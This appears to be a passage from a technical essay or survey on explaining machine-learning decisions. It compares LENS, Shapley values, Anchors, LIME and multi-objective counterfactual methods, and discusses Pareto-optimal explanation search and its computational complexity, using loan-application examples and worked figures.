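Of the 50 applicants with degrees, 5 were approved, so a degree has a sufficiency of 10% for approval. Of the 15 approved applicants, 5 had degrees, so its necessity is 33%. A more common approach, which goes back to Pearl, measures necessity by whether the outcome disappears when the factor is removed. Since 80% of applicants without degrees were refused, this approach would make a degree look largely necessary, even though most successful applicants don't have one. Watson and colleagues reasonably describe the 80% as the sufficiency of having no degree for being refused.

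Their own measure has a different weakness, which is that it can give a high score to a feature the bank ignores. If 98% of applicants have a phone and the bank ignores phones, having a phone has a necessity of about 98%. Anne would have to compare that figure with the share of all applicants who have phones to see that it means nothing.

A reviewer worried that nothing prevents users from proposing factors that make no sense. Watson and colleagues replied that factors that explain nothing should score badly. But the factor "is someone the bank's model approves" scores 100% on both measures, for the same reason "one-like" was a perfect explanation of the digit classifier.

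### Letting the asker rank the factors

Anne also gives LENS a preference ordering over factors and a threshold *τ* for sufficiency. A factor is *τ*-minimal if its sufficiency is at least *τ* and no factor she strictly prefers to it also reaches *τ*. Suppose *τ* is 90%, and more savings would be 92% sufficient for approval, a degree 95%, and both together 99%. Anne has a new job and would rather save than go back to college, so LENS returns only savings. If she had no preference between the two, it would return savings and the degree separately. Either way, it would leave out the combination, as long as she prefers one change to two.

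LENS goes through the factors in order of preference. It skips any that are less preferred than one it has already accepted, estimates the sufficiency of the rest from sampled cases, and accepts those that reach *τ*. It then reports the share of cases with the outcome that are covered by the accepted factors or by the less preferred factors they stand for. Raising *τ* usually leaves fewer factors and lowers this coverage, so Anne may have to choose between reliable routes to a loan and a fuller list.

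Watson and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning it returns every *τ*-minimal factor and nothing else. The proof assumes the algorithm has the exact probabilities. When it has to estimate them, it uses a statistical test, and no method with the same rate of false positives can find more *τ*-minimal factors. Both results take the context, the list of factors and the ordering as given, so they can't show that any of these suits Anne's question.

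Completeness can also require a lot of computation, since thirty features have over a billion subsets. Watson and colleagues reply that the ordering can rule out many subsets without testing them, and that people couldn't use an explanation with dozens of conditions. For spam emails, they replaced the raw text with about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, which introduces LENS, requires the asker's preference ordering to be complete, so that she can compare any two factors. With a complete ordering, LENS would return only her favourite sufficient factor and any that tied with it. The experiments instead used orderings that leave many pairs unranked, which is why LENS could return several different explanations.

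### Familiar methods as special cases

Several existing methods turn out to use sufficiency in some form. With suitable contexts:

- A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the sufficiency of the sets of features it joins.
- Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that hold a prediction in place, measures their "precision", which is the same as their sufficiency for the original prediction.
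- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest factor whose sufficiency for the opposite outcome reaches *τ*.

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with SHAP, Anchors and DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals. On German loan applications and spam emails, they compared SHAP's top-ranked features with the best LENS set of the same size, from one feature to nine. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size. On 100 loan applications, Anchors missed the 90% threshold in 14 cases and LENS in none. LENS also found easier changes than DiCE did for the vast majority of 50 people in an income dataset.

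These results show that an exhaustive search works, but they are less informative about which explanations are better. LENS searches for sets with high sufficiency and SHAP doesn't, so it would be surprising if SHAP scored higher on that measure.

The preferences in these experiments were also artificial, because Watson and colleagues favoured smaller sets of features, or smaller changes to their values, without asking anyone what they would find easy. In a causal example, the top-ranked suggestion for a 23-year-old man seeking a loan was to become 24, and another was to become female. They had set *τ* to zero for this example, so the suggested changes did not have to be likely to get him the loan.

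Later work has developed the sufficiency and necessity measures more than the preferences. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two measures in one objective and reports that many common methods don't reliably find either sufficient or necessary features. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies similar tests to language models by checking whether the features a model cites for its decision affect that decision more than the ones it leaves out.

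Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for whole regions of inputs. They measure a region by multiplying the share of inputs inside it that produce an outcome by the share of inputs outside it that don't. On the German loan data, their method scored 0.750 and LENS scored 0.507. On a mushroom dataset, the scores were 0.988 and 0.250. But LENS selects features for one case, so they had to turn its output into regions to score it. Their measure also uses the version of necessity that Watson and colleagues reject, and their method doesn't take an asker's preferences into account. Its regions can be hard to read, since a boundary in ten features can have up to 66 coefficients.

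### What happens to the three goals

Neither method gives an explanation separate scores for accuracy, simplicity and relevance:

| | Rational Shapley values | LENS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A constraint: attributions must add up to the gap between the asker's prediction and the group's average | Scored as sufficiency, then a constraint: it must reach *τ* |
| Simplicity | Not scored: there is one number per feature | Part of the asker's ordering |
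| Relevance | Scored by the reward, and constrained by the comparison group | Part of the asker's ordering, and of her choice of context |

The accuracy constraint on rational Shapley values is weak because it fixes only their total. In the lending example, Bob could have attributed −21 to income and 0 to debt and still satisfied it. The other Shapley conditions rule this out, but none of them measures how well Alice could use the numbers to predict the model's output. LENS has a more useful constraint, because *τ* specifies how often a listed change would work within the context.

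LENS puts simplicity and relevance into a single ordering, so if Anne likes an explanation because it is short but dislikes it because it mentions college, she has to settle the conflict herself before the algorithm starts.

### Where do the preferences come from?

Researchers who study recourse (advice on how to get a better decision) have had to ask people what they want. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) considers three ways to do this. People can mark the features they cannot change, mark those and rank the rest by difficulty, or rate each feature on a scale. The paper assumes people will answer truthfully, because a false answer would only get them worse advice. This seems right for someone who wants a loan, but someone who is thinking of suing the bank may not want to tell it how much she would pay for a lawyer.

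Another approach is to infer preferences from choices. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes interviews in which people chose between two routes to a loan, such as raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 or asking for $9,000 instead of $10,000. If someone chose the higher income, the interviewer raised the target to $6,000, then $6,500, until the person switched. The switching point gave a rough limit on the change that person would accept. The researchers also used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate, from a series of paired choices, how much each feature mattered to each person.

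Either approach could supply the ordering for LENS, which requires only a person's preferences among changes. Rational Shapley values require much more, because Ruth would have to assign a utility to every pair of action and outcome and estimate how likely each outcome was after seeing each possible set of attributions. Watson suggests that users could rank the sets of attributions informally instead, but someone who can already tell which attributions are most useful to her has little need for an algorithm to choose them.

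Neither method has good evidence from real users. Watson's askers for rational Shapley values were imaginary, and Watson and colleagues left user studies of LENS to future work. A fairly simple experiment could test the main idea behind rational Shapley values. Researchers could give refused applicants attributions that compare them either with the average or with approved applicants, then see which group more often picked a change that the model would accept.

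### Causal criteria without the asker's goals

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, set three requirements for attributions that answer a why-question:

- Causal admissibility: a variable gets no credit if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation that fits the observations.
- Explanatory power: a variable gets some credit whenever any admissible method would give it some. Without this rule, a method could pass the first test by giving every variable zero.
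- Normality: if two causes have the same effect, the more unusual one gets more credit. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people prefer to explain events by abnormal causes.

Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which compare the actual causes with values drawn from ordinary cases and use a structural causal model to work out what would have happened. For example, a forest might burn only if there is both oxygen and lightning, with oxygen present 99.9% of the time and lightning 1%, independently. After a fire, lightning gets a credit of about 0.99 and oxygen about 0.0005. Lee and colleagues prove that their method meets all three of their requirements, although one of these, explanatory power, can fail in exceptional causal models that have probability zero.

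The method requires estimates of what would have happened in cases nobody observed, and data often narrow these only to a range. The asker can choose which variables the explanation may mention, but the method does not use her utilities. What counts as normal also depends on the population. After a fire in a laboratory that keeps oxygen out, an investigator would want the explanation to attribute the fire mostly to oxygen, so she would need a baseline of ordinary days in that laboratory.

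## How are the best available trade-offs computed?

In the explanation game, Bob tries a few algorithms and compares the explanations they produce. He could find better trade-offs by having a program search thousands or millions of possible explanations. The program could optimise a weighted sum of the goals, optimise one goal within limits on the others, or look for the whole Pareto frontier.

### Weights, limits and frontiers

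Suppose Bob has only three explanations to choose from, with scores from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Explanation | Error | Complexity | Total, if error has weight *w* and complexity 1 − *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0 | *w* |

None of them dominates another. But *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, so one of the two is always 0.5 or less, and B never has the lowest total. Bob won't find B, whatever weights he tries. On a graph of the two scores, B lies above the straight line between A and C, where a weighted sum can't reach it. Yet Alice may well prefer B, since A and C each have the worst possible score on one goal.

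Bob can find B by setting a complexity limit of 0.7 and asking for the lowest error within it. According to *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021), most programs that build simple stand-ins for a model work this way, for example by finding the most accurate tree below a certain size. But Bob has to choose the limit before he knows how it will affect the error. With a limit of 0.59 he would get C, without learning that raising the limit by 0.01 would cut the error from 1 to 0.6.

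One can find the whole frontier by repeating the search at every possible complexity limit and choosing the simplest option whenever several tie for the lowest error. This takes more computing, and somebody still has to choose from the results, but it reveals options that a single limit would have narrowly excluded.

### Searching for small trees

Torfah and colleagues compute the whole frontier for decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Their method needs only the target model's outputs on randomly chosen inputs. A diagram's accuracy is the share of these inputs on which it matches the model. Its explainability score is higher if it has fewer nodes and uses questions that the user prefers.

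They turn the search into a weighted MaxSAT problem, which is a list of logical conditions. Some are compulsory, and each of the others earns points if it holds. A solver tries to meet all the compulsory conditions and earn as many points as possible. Here, the compulsory conditions ensure the solution is a properly formed diagram. The diagram earns points for each sample it gets right, each node it leaves unused and each question the user likes.

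Those points are a weighted sum, so one search could miss explanations like B. Torfah and colleagues therefore repeat the search within limited ranges of scores. Any diagram on the frontier divides the other possible scores into four regions. No diagram is better on both goals, and any diagram that is worse on both is dominated, so the program searches only the two regions where one goal improves and the other gets worse. It then divides those regions again around whatever it finds. With the three explanations above, it might find A and C first and then B, the only one with a complexity between theirs. Torfah and colleagues prove that the program eventually finds one diagram for every combination of scores on the frontier.

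In one example, a module decides whether an aeroplane should trust its camera to keep it near the centre line of a runway. One diagram on the frontier had an accuracy of 61% and an explainability of 0.95, another had 94% and 0.71, and a third had 90% and 0.89. Under the third, the plane trusts the camera in the morning if it starts within 2.5 metres of the line, or at any time if it starts within half a metre. Of these three, a weighted sum would pick the third unless one goal had at least four and a half times the weight of the other. That would be a good choice here, but the user wouldn't learn that gaining the last four points of accuracy lowers explainability from 0.89 to 0.71.

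With diagrams of up to seven nodes and three to six features, the program typically took 1 to 18 seconds to find a point on the frontier, but the slowest took almost 22 minutes. Each frontier had three to seven points.

The guarantee covers the samples, and extending it to the model requires a further argument. Torfah and colleagues used 333 samples for the runway module. That is enough to come within 5 percentage points of the best accuracy, with 95% confidence, if some diagram in the class matches the module perfectly. A perfect match is doubtful for diagrams of seven nodes, especially when the target is a neural network. Without that assumption, their formula requires about 14,000 samples, and the MaxSAT problem grows in proportion.

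### What a local guarantee is worth

Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, gave up the global guarantee to make the search faster. They call a tree locally Pareto-optimal if no tree with similar scores dominates it, and the user sets how similar the scores must be. Suppose the window for accuracy is 2 percentage points and a tree matches the model on 91% of samples. The guarantee rules out an equally explainable tree that scores 92%, but not one that scores 97%. Explainability has its own window, so a tree that scores 92% and is much more explainable could also exist. "Local" refers only to the scores, so a tree inside the window could be built from completely different questions.

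Their program, ALPO, works in two phases. The first is a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds decision trees one node at a time, completes them at random, and spends more time on the partial trees that have led to good scores. It keeps the best trade-offs found so far, so the user can stop it at any point. In the second phase, a satisfiability solver looks for a tree that dominates one of these within the window. If it finds one, the program replaces the old tree and checks again. If it proves that none exists, the program certifies the tree. If time runs out first, the user still gets the tree, but without a guarantee.

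Joshi and colleagues limited the trees to five questions and gave each program 20 minutes. The older program by Torfah and colleagues finished on two of the four main benchmarks, and ALPO's first phase found 8 of the 12 points on those two frontiers. On the other two benchmarks, which had six and eight features, the older program returned nothing, while ALPO returned at least four trees for each and certified two. When given five minutes, ALPO still returned some trees but certified fewer.

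Limiting an explanation to five questions matters little, because people have to read it. The global method's failure with only eight features is more worrying.

The certificates also apply only to the samples. For the runway module, the second phase replaced a tree that scored 91.6% with an equally explainable one that scored 91.8%, a difference of about one sample out of 435. With 435 samples, even a single tree chosen in advance would have a margin of error of two or three points either way, which is as wide as the window. The paper's statistical guarantee is much looser, at 25 percentage points.

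### Counterfactuals with several goals

In a counterfactual explanation, the trade-offs are between different ways of changing the asker's file. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, describe their method as the first to treat this search as a problem with several separate goals. They score each altered file on four, and lower is better:

1. How far the model's prediction is from the range the asker wants.
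2. How far the file is from her own. For each feature, this is the size of the change divided by the feature's range, or 1 if a category changes. The score is the average over all features.
3. How many features change.
4. How far the file is from the nearest real person in the data, measured in the same way as the second goal.

*counterfactuals* (2023), which describes an R package for such methods, calls these goals validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

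Dandl and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm. In their benchmark, it starts with 20 altered versions of the asker's file, and the more a feature influences her prediction, the more likely it is to be changed at the start. In each generation, the program mixes features from different files and changes some at random. It then ranks the files in layers and keeps the best layers. The first layer contains the files that no other file dominates, the second contains those that only the first layer dominates, and so on. When choosing within a layer, the program favors files that differ from the others in both their scores and their features, to give the asker varied options. After 175 generations, it has tried a few thousand files, but none is guaranteed to be on the true frontier.

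Dandl and colleagues tried their method on a 22-year-old woman applying for a four-year loan. A model gave her a 41% chance of being a good risk, and she needed 50%. The program found 136 counterfactuals, 82 of which reached that target. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them also changed the amount. This agreement is useful because it suggests that the length of the loan matters most. But few applicants would read 82 suggestions, and Dandl and colleagues left open how people should choose among them.

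In a comparison on ten datasets, the new method's counterfactuals dominated all of those from DiCE and, depending on the dataset, between 31% and 100% of those from Recourse. The share was below 100% on some datasets because Recourse's counterfactuals often stayed closer to the original file. The new method had an advantage because the comparison used the four goals it optimises.

A low score on the fourth goal doesn't guarantee that a file is realistic. For one patient with a high predicted risk of diabetes, two of the six counterfactuals in the paper lower her blood glucose from 120 to about 3, which nobody could survive. Their plausibility scores were still only 0.05 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is an average over eight features, so one impossible value adds at most 0.125.

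### Cutting branches

MAPOCAM, which Raimundo, Nonato and Poco published in 2022, replaces evolution with a systematic search. De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, describe how it works and then extend it. MAPOCAM allows each feature a fixed list of values. With ten features and ten values each, there are ten billion combinations, so it uses a strategy called branch and bound to skip most of them. It starts from the asker's file and changes one feature at a time, trying small changes before large ones. It abandons a line of search if:

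- it has already found a counterfactual that costs no more on any goal, since further changes can only add to the cost;
- the file has more changes than the asker allows;
- even the most favourable values of the remaining features couldn't bring the prediction up to the threshold.

The third test requires an upper limit on the prediction. This limit is easy to calculate if each feature always pushes the prediction in one direction, and it can also be calculated for ensembles of trees. For a neural network, MAPOCAM has no such limit and has to search much more.

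P2CE estimates the limit from SHAP values by assuming that each remaining feature could contribute as much as it ever does in a large sample. It also rejects outliers using an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separate the cases in the data from one another. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few splits. The SHAP estimate makes P2CE fast for any model, but it ignores the error that arises when changing some features shifts the SHAP values of others. P2CE can therefore abandon a branch that contains a good counterfactual, and its results are Pareto-optimal only if the estimates are high enough.

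### Measuring a frontier

Researchers often use hypervolume to compare two programs that each return several explanations. They choose a reference point with bad scores on every goal and measure the area, or the volume with more than two goals, between it and the frontier. A larger hypervolume is better.

The result depends on the reference point. If it is (1, 1), explanations A and C from the first table add nothing, because each is as bad as the reference point on one goal. B adds a square of 0.4 by 0.4, so it accounts for the entire hypervolume of 0.16. If the reference point is (2, 2), the hypervolume is 3 without B and 3.16 with it, so B accounts for only about 5% of the total.

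De Oliveira and colleagues compared MAPOCAM, P2CE and DiCE on three goals: the average change in numerical features, the largest single change, and the number of features changed. These are averages for 50 people in three of their six tests:

| Data and model | Method | Hypervolume | Outliers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit, neural network | MAPOCAM | 0.41 | 11% | 118.5 |
| | P2CE | 0.39 | 1% | 0.8 |
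| | DiCE | 0.27 | 93% | 0.3 |
| American incomes, neural network | MAPOCAM | 0.42 | 58% | 6.2 |
| | P2CE | 0.40 | 11% | 2.3 |
| | DiCE | 0.27 | 87% | 0.2 |
| American incomes, boosted trees | MAPOCAM | 0.58 | 14% | 0.9 |
| | P2CE | 0.48 | 1% | 0.9 |
| | DiCE | 0.35 | 90% | 0.2 |

In the first test, P2CE was almost 150 times as fast as MAPOCAM and its hypervolume was nearly as large. In the third test, P2CE was no faster and its hypervolume was clearly smaller. But plausibility isn't one of the three goals, so MAPOCAM's hypervolume fully counts counterfactuals that describe hardly anyone. Removing the outliers from MAPOCAM's results afterwards wouldn't give the same results as P2CE, because an outlier may have displaced a realistic counterfactual that scored slightly worse on those goals.

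### Where is the asker's utility?

One person in the income data was unmarried, had no degree and worked 30 hours a week. DiCE suggested working 97 hours a week. P2CE produced three options, none of them an outlier: get married and get a degree, get married and work 52 hours, or get married, work 36 hours and make a capital gain of 7,520. Someone could easily have any of these profiles, but that doesn't make marriage good advice, and counting changes gives it the same weight as any other change.

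None of these programs calculates how valuable an explanation is to the person who asked for it. The counterfactual methods instead use how hard it is to change features, which is a reasonable substitute if that person wants to change the outcome. It doesn't suit Alice, who is deciding whether to sue. She needs to know that the bank would have lent to her if she had been white, and she can't change her race. Dandl and colleagues let users freeze features such as gender, and de Oliveira and colleagues left out characteristics that people can't change. Both choices make sense for advice about loans, but freezing race would hide the counterfactual that Alice needs.

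Torfah and colleagues come closer to accounting for relevance by letting users say which questions they prefer. If Alice gave race a high weight, she would see more diagrams that mention it. But the weight is part of the explainability score and doesn't depend on what she might do with the answer. Bob would have to score relevance during the search, because a relevant explanation that is slightly longer or less accurate may be missing from the finished frontier.

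### How hard is the search?

Finding a small tree that matches a whole model can be NP-hard, which limits the claim that the explanation game converges in polynomial time. Explaining a single decision can be harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) study two kinds of explanation in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values, if held fixed, guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the output if their values changed. Both have probabilistic versions, in which the condition only has to hold with, say, 95% probability.

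An explanation can be much shorter if it doesn't have to guarantee the model's prediction. In an invented example from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), it takes six facts about an applicant to guarantee her approval. A shorter explanation could give only her income and debt ratio, since 98% of people with the same income and debt ratio are approved.

These are earlier results for finding the smallest explanation of each kind:

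| Smallest set of features that ... | Model is a decision tree | Model is a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| could change the output | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| guarantees the output | NP-hard | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |
| makes the output likely enough | NP-hard | NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard |

With a decision tree, a computer can follow the branches to check quickly whether a proposed set of features guarantees the output, but choosing the set is hard. With a neural network, checking is hard too, because the output has to stay the same for every combination of the other features. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ involve deciding whether some choice works in all cases. In NP<sup>PP</sup>, the choice only has to work in enough cases, so the computer has to count as well as search. Most computer scientists think both classes contain problems harder than any in NP. With 30 yes/no features, there are 142,506 sets of five, and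 each leaves 33.6 million combinations of the other 25, so checking them all would take nearly five trillion runs of the model.

Koriche and colleagues extend the last result to weighted sums. Each sum uses at most *k* features and must exactly equal the model's output for the asker's own file. For example, a low debt ratio might subtract 3 percentage points from someone's interest rate and a short credit history might add 11, for a rate of 8%. Koriche and colleagues measure how far the model's outputs for all inputs with the same total are from its output for the asker. They call this the relevance error, although it doesn't depend on the asker's utilities. They prove that, for neural networks, deciding whether any such explanation keeps this error below a given limit is NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard.

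They get round this by minimising a different error, the average squared gap between the explanation and the model on inputs near the asker's. Bob can estimate this from samples. If *R* is the relevance error and *F* is the new one, then

$$R \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k F$$

where a larger *σ* keeps the samples closer to the asker's file. With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 when *σ* is 1 and 1.3 when it is 3. A small *F* therefore guarantees a small *R*, but the reverse isn't true, so the method can overlook good explanations. An exact solver found the best explanation for the samples within seconds on small and medium problems, but could no longer prove that it had done so on the largest. A faster approximate method gave nearly the same relevance error, and both did better than LIME on that measure.

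Bassan and colleagues found that explaining the whole model can be easier than explaining one decision. Suppose a bank refuses only people who have debts and no guarantor, and the four possible kinds of applicant are equally common. Alice has debts and a guarantor, so the bank approves her:

| Features held fixed | Chance that the output stays the same as Alice's | Average of this chance over all applicants |
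|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| Debts | 50% | 75% |
| Debts and guarantor | 100% | 100% |

Fixing one more feature can make the explanation for Alice worse. A program that removes features one at a time can therefore stop too early, because removing either of two features may fail even though removing both would work. The average over all applicants, however, never falls when a feature is added, so if removing each feature on its own would make the average too low, so would removing several.

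Bassan and colleagues use this to prove that a program can find such a set in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if it averages over a fixed dataset. That set may not be the smallest possible, but a program can also find one whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For single decisions, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest, unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

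The easier problem also has a less informative answer. From a global sufficient reason, a regulator might learn that income, debts and postcode determine 95% of a bank's decisions, but not whether a higher income helps or which postcodes count against an applicant.

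## How do attributions, rules and counterfactuals compare?

Watson and Floridi used the explanation game to judge the methods available in 2020. They concluded that linear methods such as LIME and SHAP are unstable where a model's output bends sharply, and don't let the asker choose a contrast. Rule lists can capture interactions that linear methods can't, and counterfactual explanations allow a contrast. They wrote that no method explicitly took the asker's interests into account.

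We can check these verdicts by describing the choices each method makes for Bob: what form the explanation takes, which inputs it has to match, what Alice's output is compared with, and how the explanation is kept simple.

### Two ways to fit a weighted sum

For a text, LIME deletes words at random to make many variations, runs the model on each, and fits its weighted sum to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* defines the explanation as

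$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The first term is the squared error of the explanation *g* against the model *f*, with more weight (*π*) on variations closer to the original input *x*. The second is a penalty for complexity. For texts and images, this penalty is zero for up to *K* features and infinite for more. Someone has to choose *K* beforehand, and LIME then looks for the most accurate sum it can find with *K* features, instead of trading accuracy off against simplicity.

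Such a sum can still be useful. One classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist.

SHAP's weights are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general formula:

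$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all *M* features, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep Alice's values and the other features take Bob's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

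Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The values must add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline, and missing features must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every case, that feature's value must not fall.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" shows that LIME's formula gives Shapley values if the complexity penalty is zero and the variations have particular weights. With ten features, a variation that keeps one feature or nine gets 70 times as much weight as one that keeps five. SHAP therefore has no neighbourhood in LIME's sense, and its objective doesn't favour short explanations.

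Merrick and Taly (2019), in a paper also called *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two features. A moving company's model recommends only men who lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift badly, and 10% are women who lift badly. No women who lift well have applied.

Suppose Bob has to explain why the model recommended one of the men, and fills in missing features from all applicants. The average output is 0.5 if he knows nothing about the man, 0.5 if he knows only his sex, 0.9 if he knows only that he lifts well, and 1 if he knows both. The Shapley values are

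$$\phi_{sex} = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.9) = 0.05$$

$$\phi_{lifting} = \tfrac12(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.45$$

Lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex, although the model requires both and would never recommend a woman.

### A baseline is a contrast

Merrick and Taly trace such results to the people with whom the method compares the applicant. They prove that an attribution of this kind is the average of separate comparisons with individual people:

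| Compared with | Share of applicants | Credit to sex | Credit to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lifts badly | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman, lifts well | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, lifts badly | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Man, lifts well | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over applicants | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Sex gets little credit because few applicants were women. If someone asks why the model recommended this man rather than a woman who lifts equally well, Bob can use the second row alone, which gives sex all the credit.

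Watson and Floridi were therefore right that SHAP compares with the average by default, but its mathematics also allows comparison with anything for which Bob can supply examples. Rational Shapley values later made use of this. Watson and Floridi's description fits LIME less well, since for texts LIME compares the original with versions that lack some of its words. If Alice asks why a digit classifier chose "7" rather than "1", Bob can also apply SHAP or LIME to the difference between the model's scores for the two digits.

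Merrick and Taly tested how the choice of comparison group affects attributions in a model of loan defaults. The model gave one high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, and the lender refused him. When he was compared with all applicants, his credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When he was compared with accepted applicants, they had attributions of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of accounts he had recently opened had the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11, so the comparison with accepted applicants mainly revealed some smaller reasons.

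The separate comparisons also give Bob a margin of error. For one prediction of hourly bicycle rentals, a sample of 100 comparisons gave the hour of the day a credit of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. On the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. That small average was misleading, because the hour had the largest effect in over 60% of the individual comparisons, but its positive and negative effects mostly cancelled out.

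### What a weighted sum can't show

LIME is unstable because its weights can change sign depending on the range it covers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, approximated a wavy curve with straight lines around one point and used them to estimate which input would lower the score to −10. The line that matched the curve most closely at the starting point gave an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. The correct input was about 2.15.

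Watson and Floridi suggest running LIME several times on slightly different data. This would expose noise from random sampling, one of the kinds of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns LIME's users not to overlook. But if every run covers the same range, they could all produce a line that slopes the wrong way for Alice's purpose, so Bob has to vary the range too. SHAP has no range to set, so its results depend more on the comparison group and on how many people Bob samples from it.

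Watson and Floridi also say that LIME and SHAP can't, even in principle, detect some nonlinear effects that rule lists can model. "Detect" is too strong for SHAP, because interactions do change Shapley values, but different interactions can produce the same values. For example, one hiring model might accept only men who lift well, another might accept anyone who is a man or lifts well, and a third might give half a point for being a man and half a point for lifting well. Compared with a woman who lifts badly, a man who lifts well gets Shapley values of 0.5 for sex and 0.5 for lifting in all three models. If he had been a woman, his score would have been 0, 1 and 0.5 respectively. Alice could work out which of these scores to expect from a rule, but not from the two Shapley values.

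### Rules that hold a prediction in place

An anchor is a rule that nearly guarantees a prediction. For example, if a film review contains both "not" and "bad", a model may almost always call it positive, whatever the other words are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, measure a rule *A* by its precision, the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same output as Alice's, and its coverage, the share of all cases to which it applies:

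$$\max_A\; cov(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(prec(A) \ge \tau) \ge 1-\delta$$

"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" sets the minimum precision for a rule, *τ*, to 95%. The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. The formula doesn't include simplicity, but it favors rules that cover more cases, and shorter rules usually do.

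An anchor makes clear where it applies, unlike LIME's weights. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs after seeing one explanation, and could answer "I don't know":

| Data | Explanation | Cases they predicted | Correct when they did | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
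| | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| | Anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 13.0 |
| Reoffending | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |

On the income data, students using LIME predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and about 28% incorrectly. Those using anchors predicted about 43% correctly and made no mistakes. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct prediction does good, anchors are better, by 43 points to 33. If it does half as much harm, LIME is better, by 47 to 43. Which explanation is more useful therefore depends on how much a mistake would harm Alice, and neither method takes that into account.

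On the reoffending data, LIME was about as reliable as anchors and covered more than twice as many cases. After a second explanation, LIME was slightly more reliable than anchors on incomes (89.9% against 87.4%) but much less reliable on reoffending (72.9% against 95.8%). Anchors' clearest advantages were speed and reliability on questions about two images, where students were right 93.0% and 98.9% of the time with anchors, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME.

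Anchors work less well near a model's decision threshold. One man had a predicted 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status, so it covers hardly anyone else. Alice also can't learn from an anchor what the model would do if one of its conditions failed.

### Counterfactuals and a mistaken description

Wachter and colleagues look for the closest file to Alice's that would get the output she wanted. If *x* is her file, *x′* the altered one and *y′* the desired output, they solve

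$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{MAD_k}$$

In practice, they minimise the total, raise *λ* and repeat until the output is close enough to *y′*. *MAD* is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much a feature usually varies. If incomes typically differ from the median by €10,000, a change of €5,000 counts as 0.5.

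Wachter and colleagues' method keeps the target model fixed and adjusts the input with ADAM, a standard optimisation algorithm. Watson and Floridi incorrectly write that it uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network creates artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They may have confused GANs with adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that fool a classifier, which Wachter and colleagues discuss in their article.

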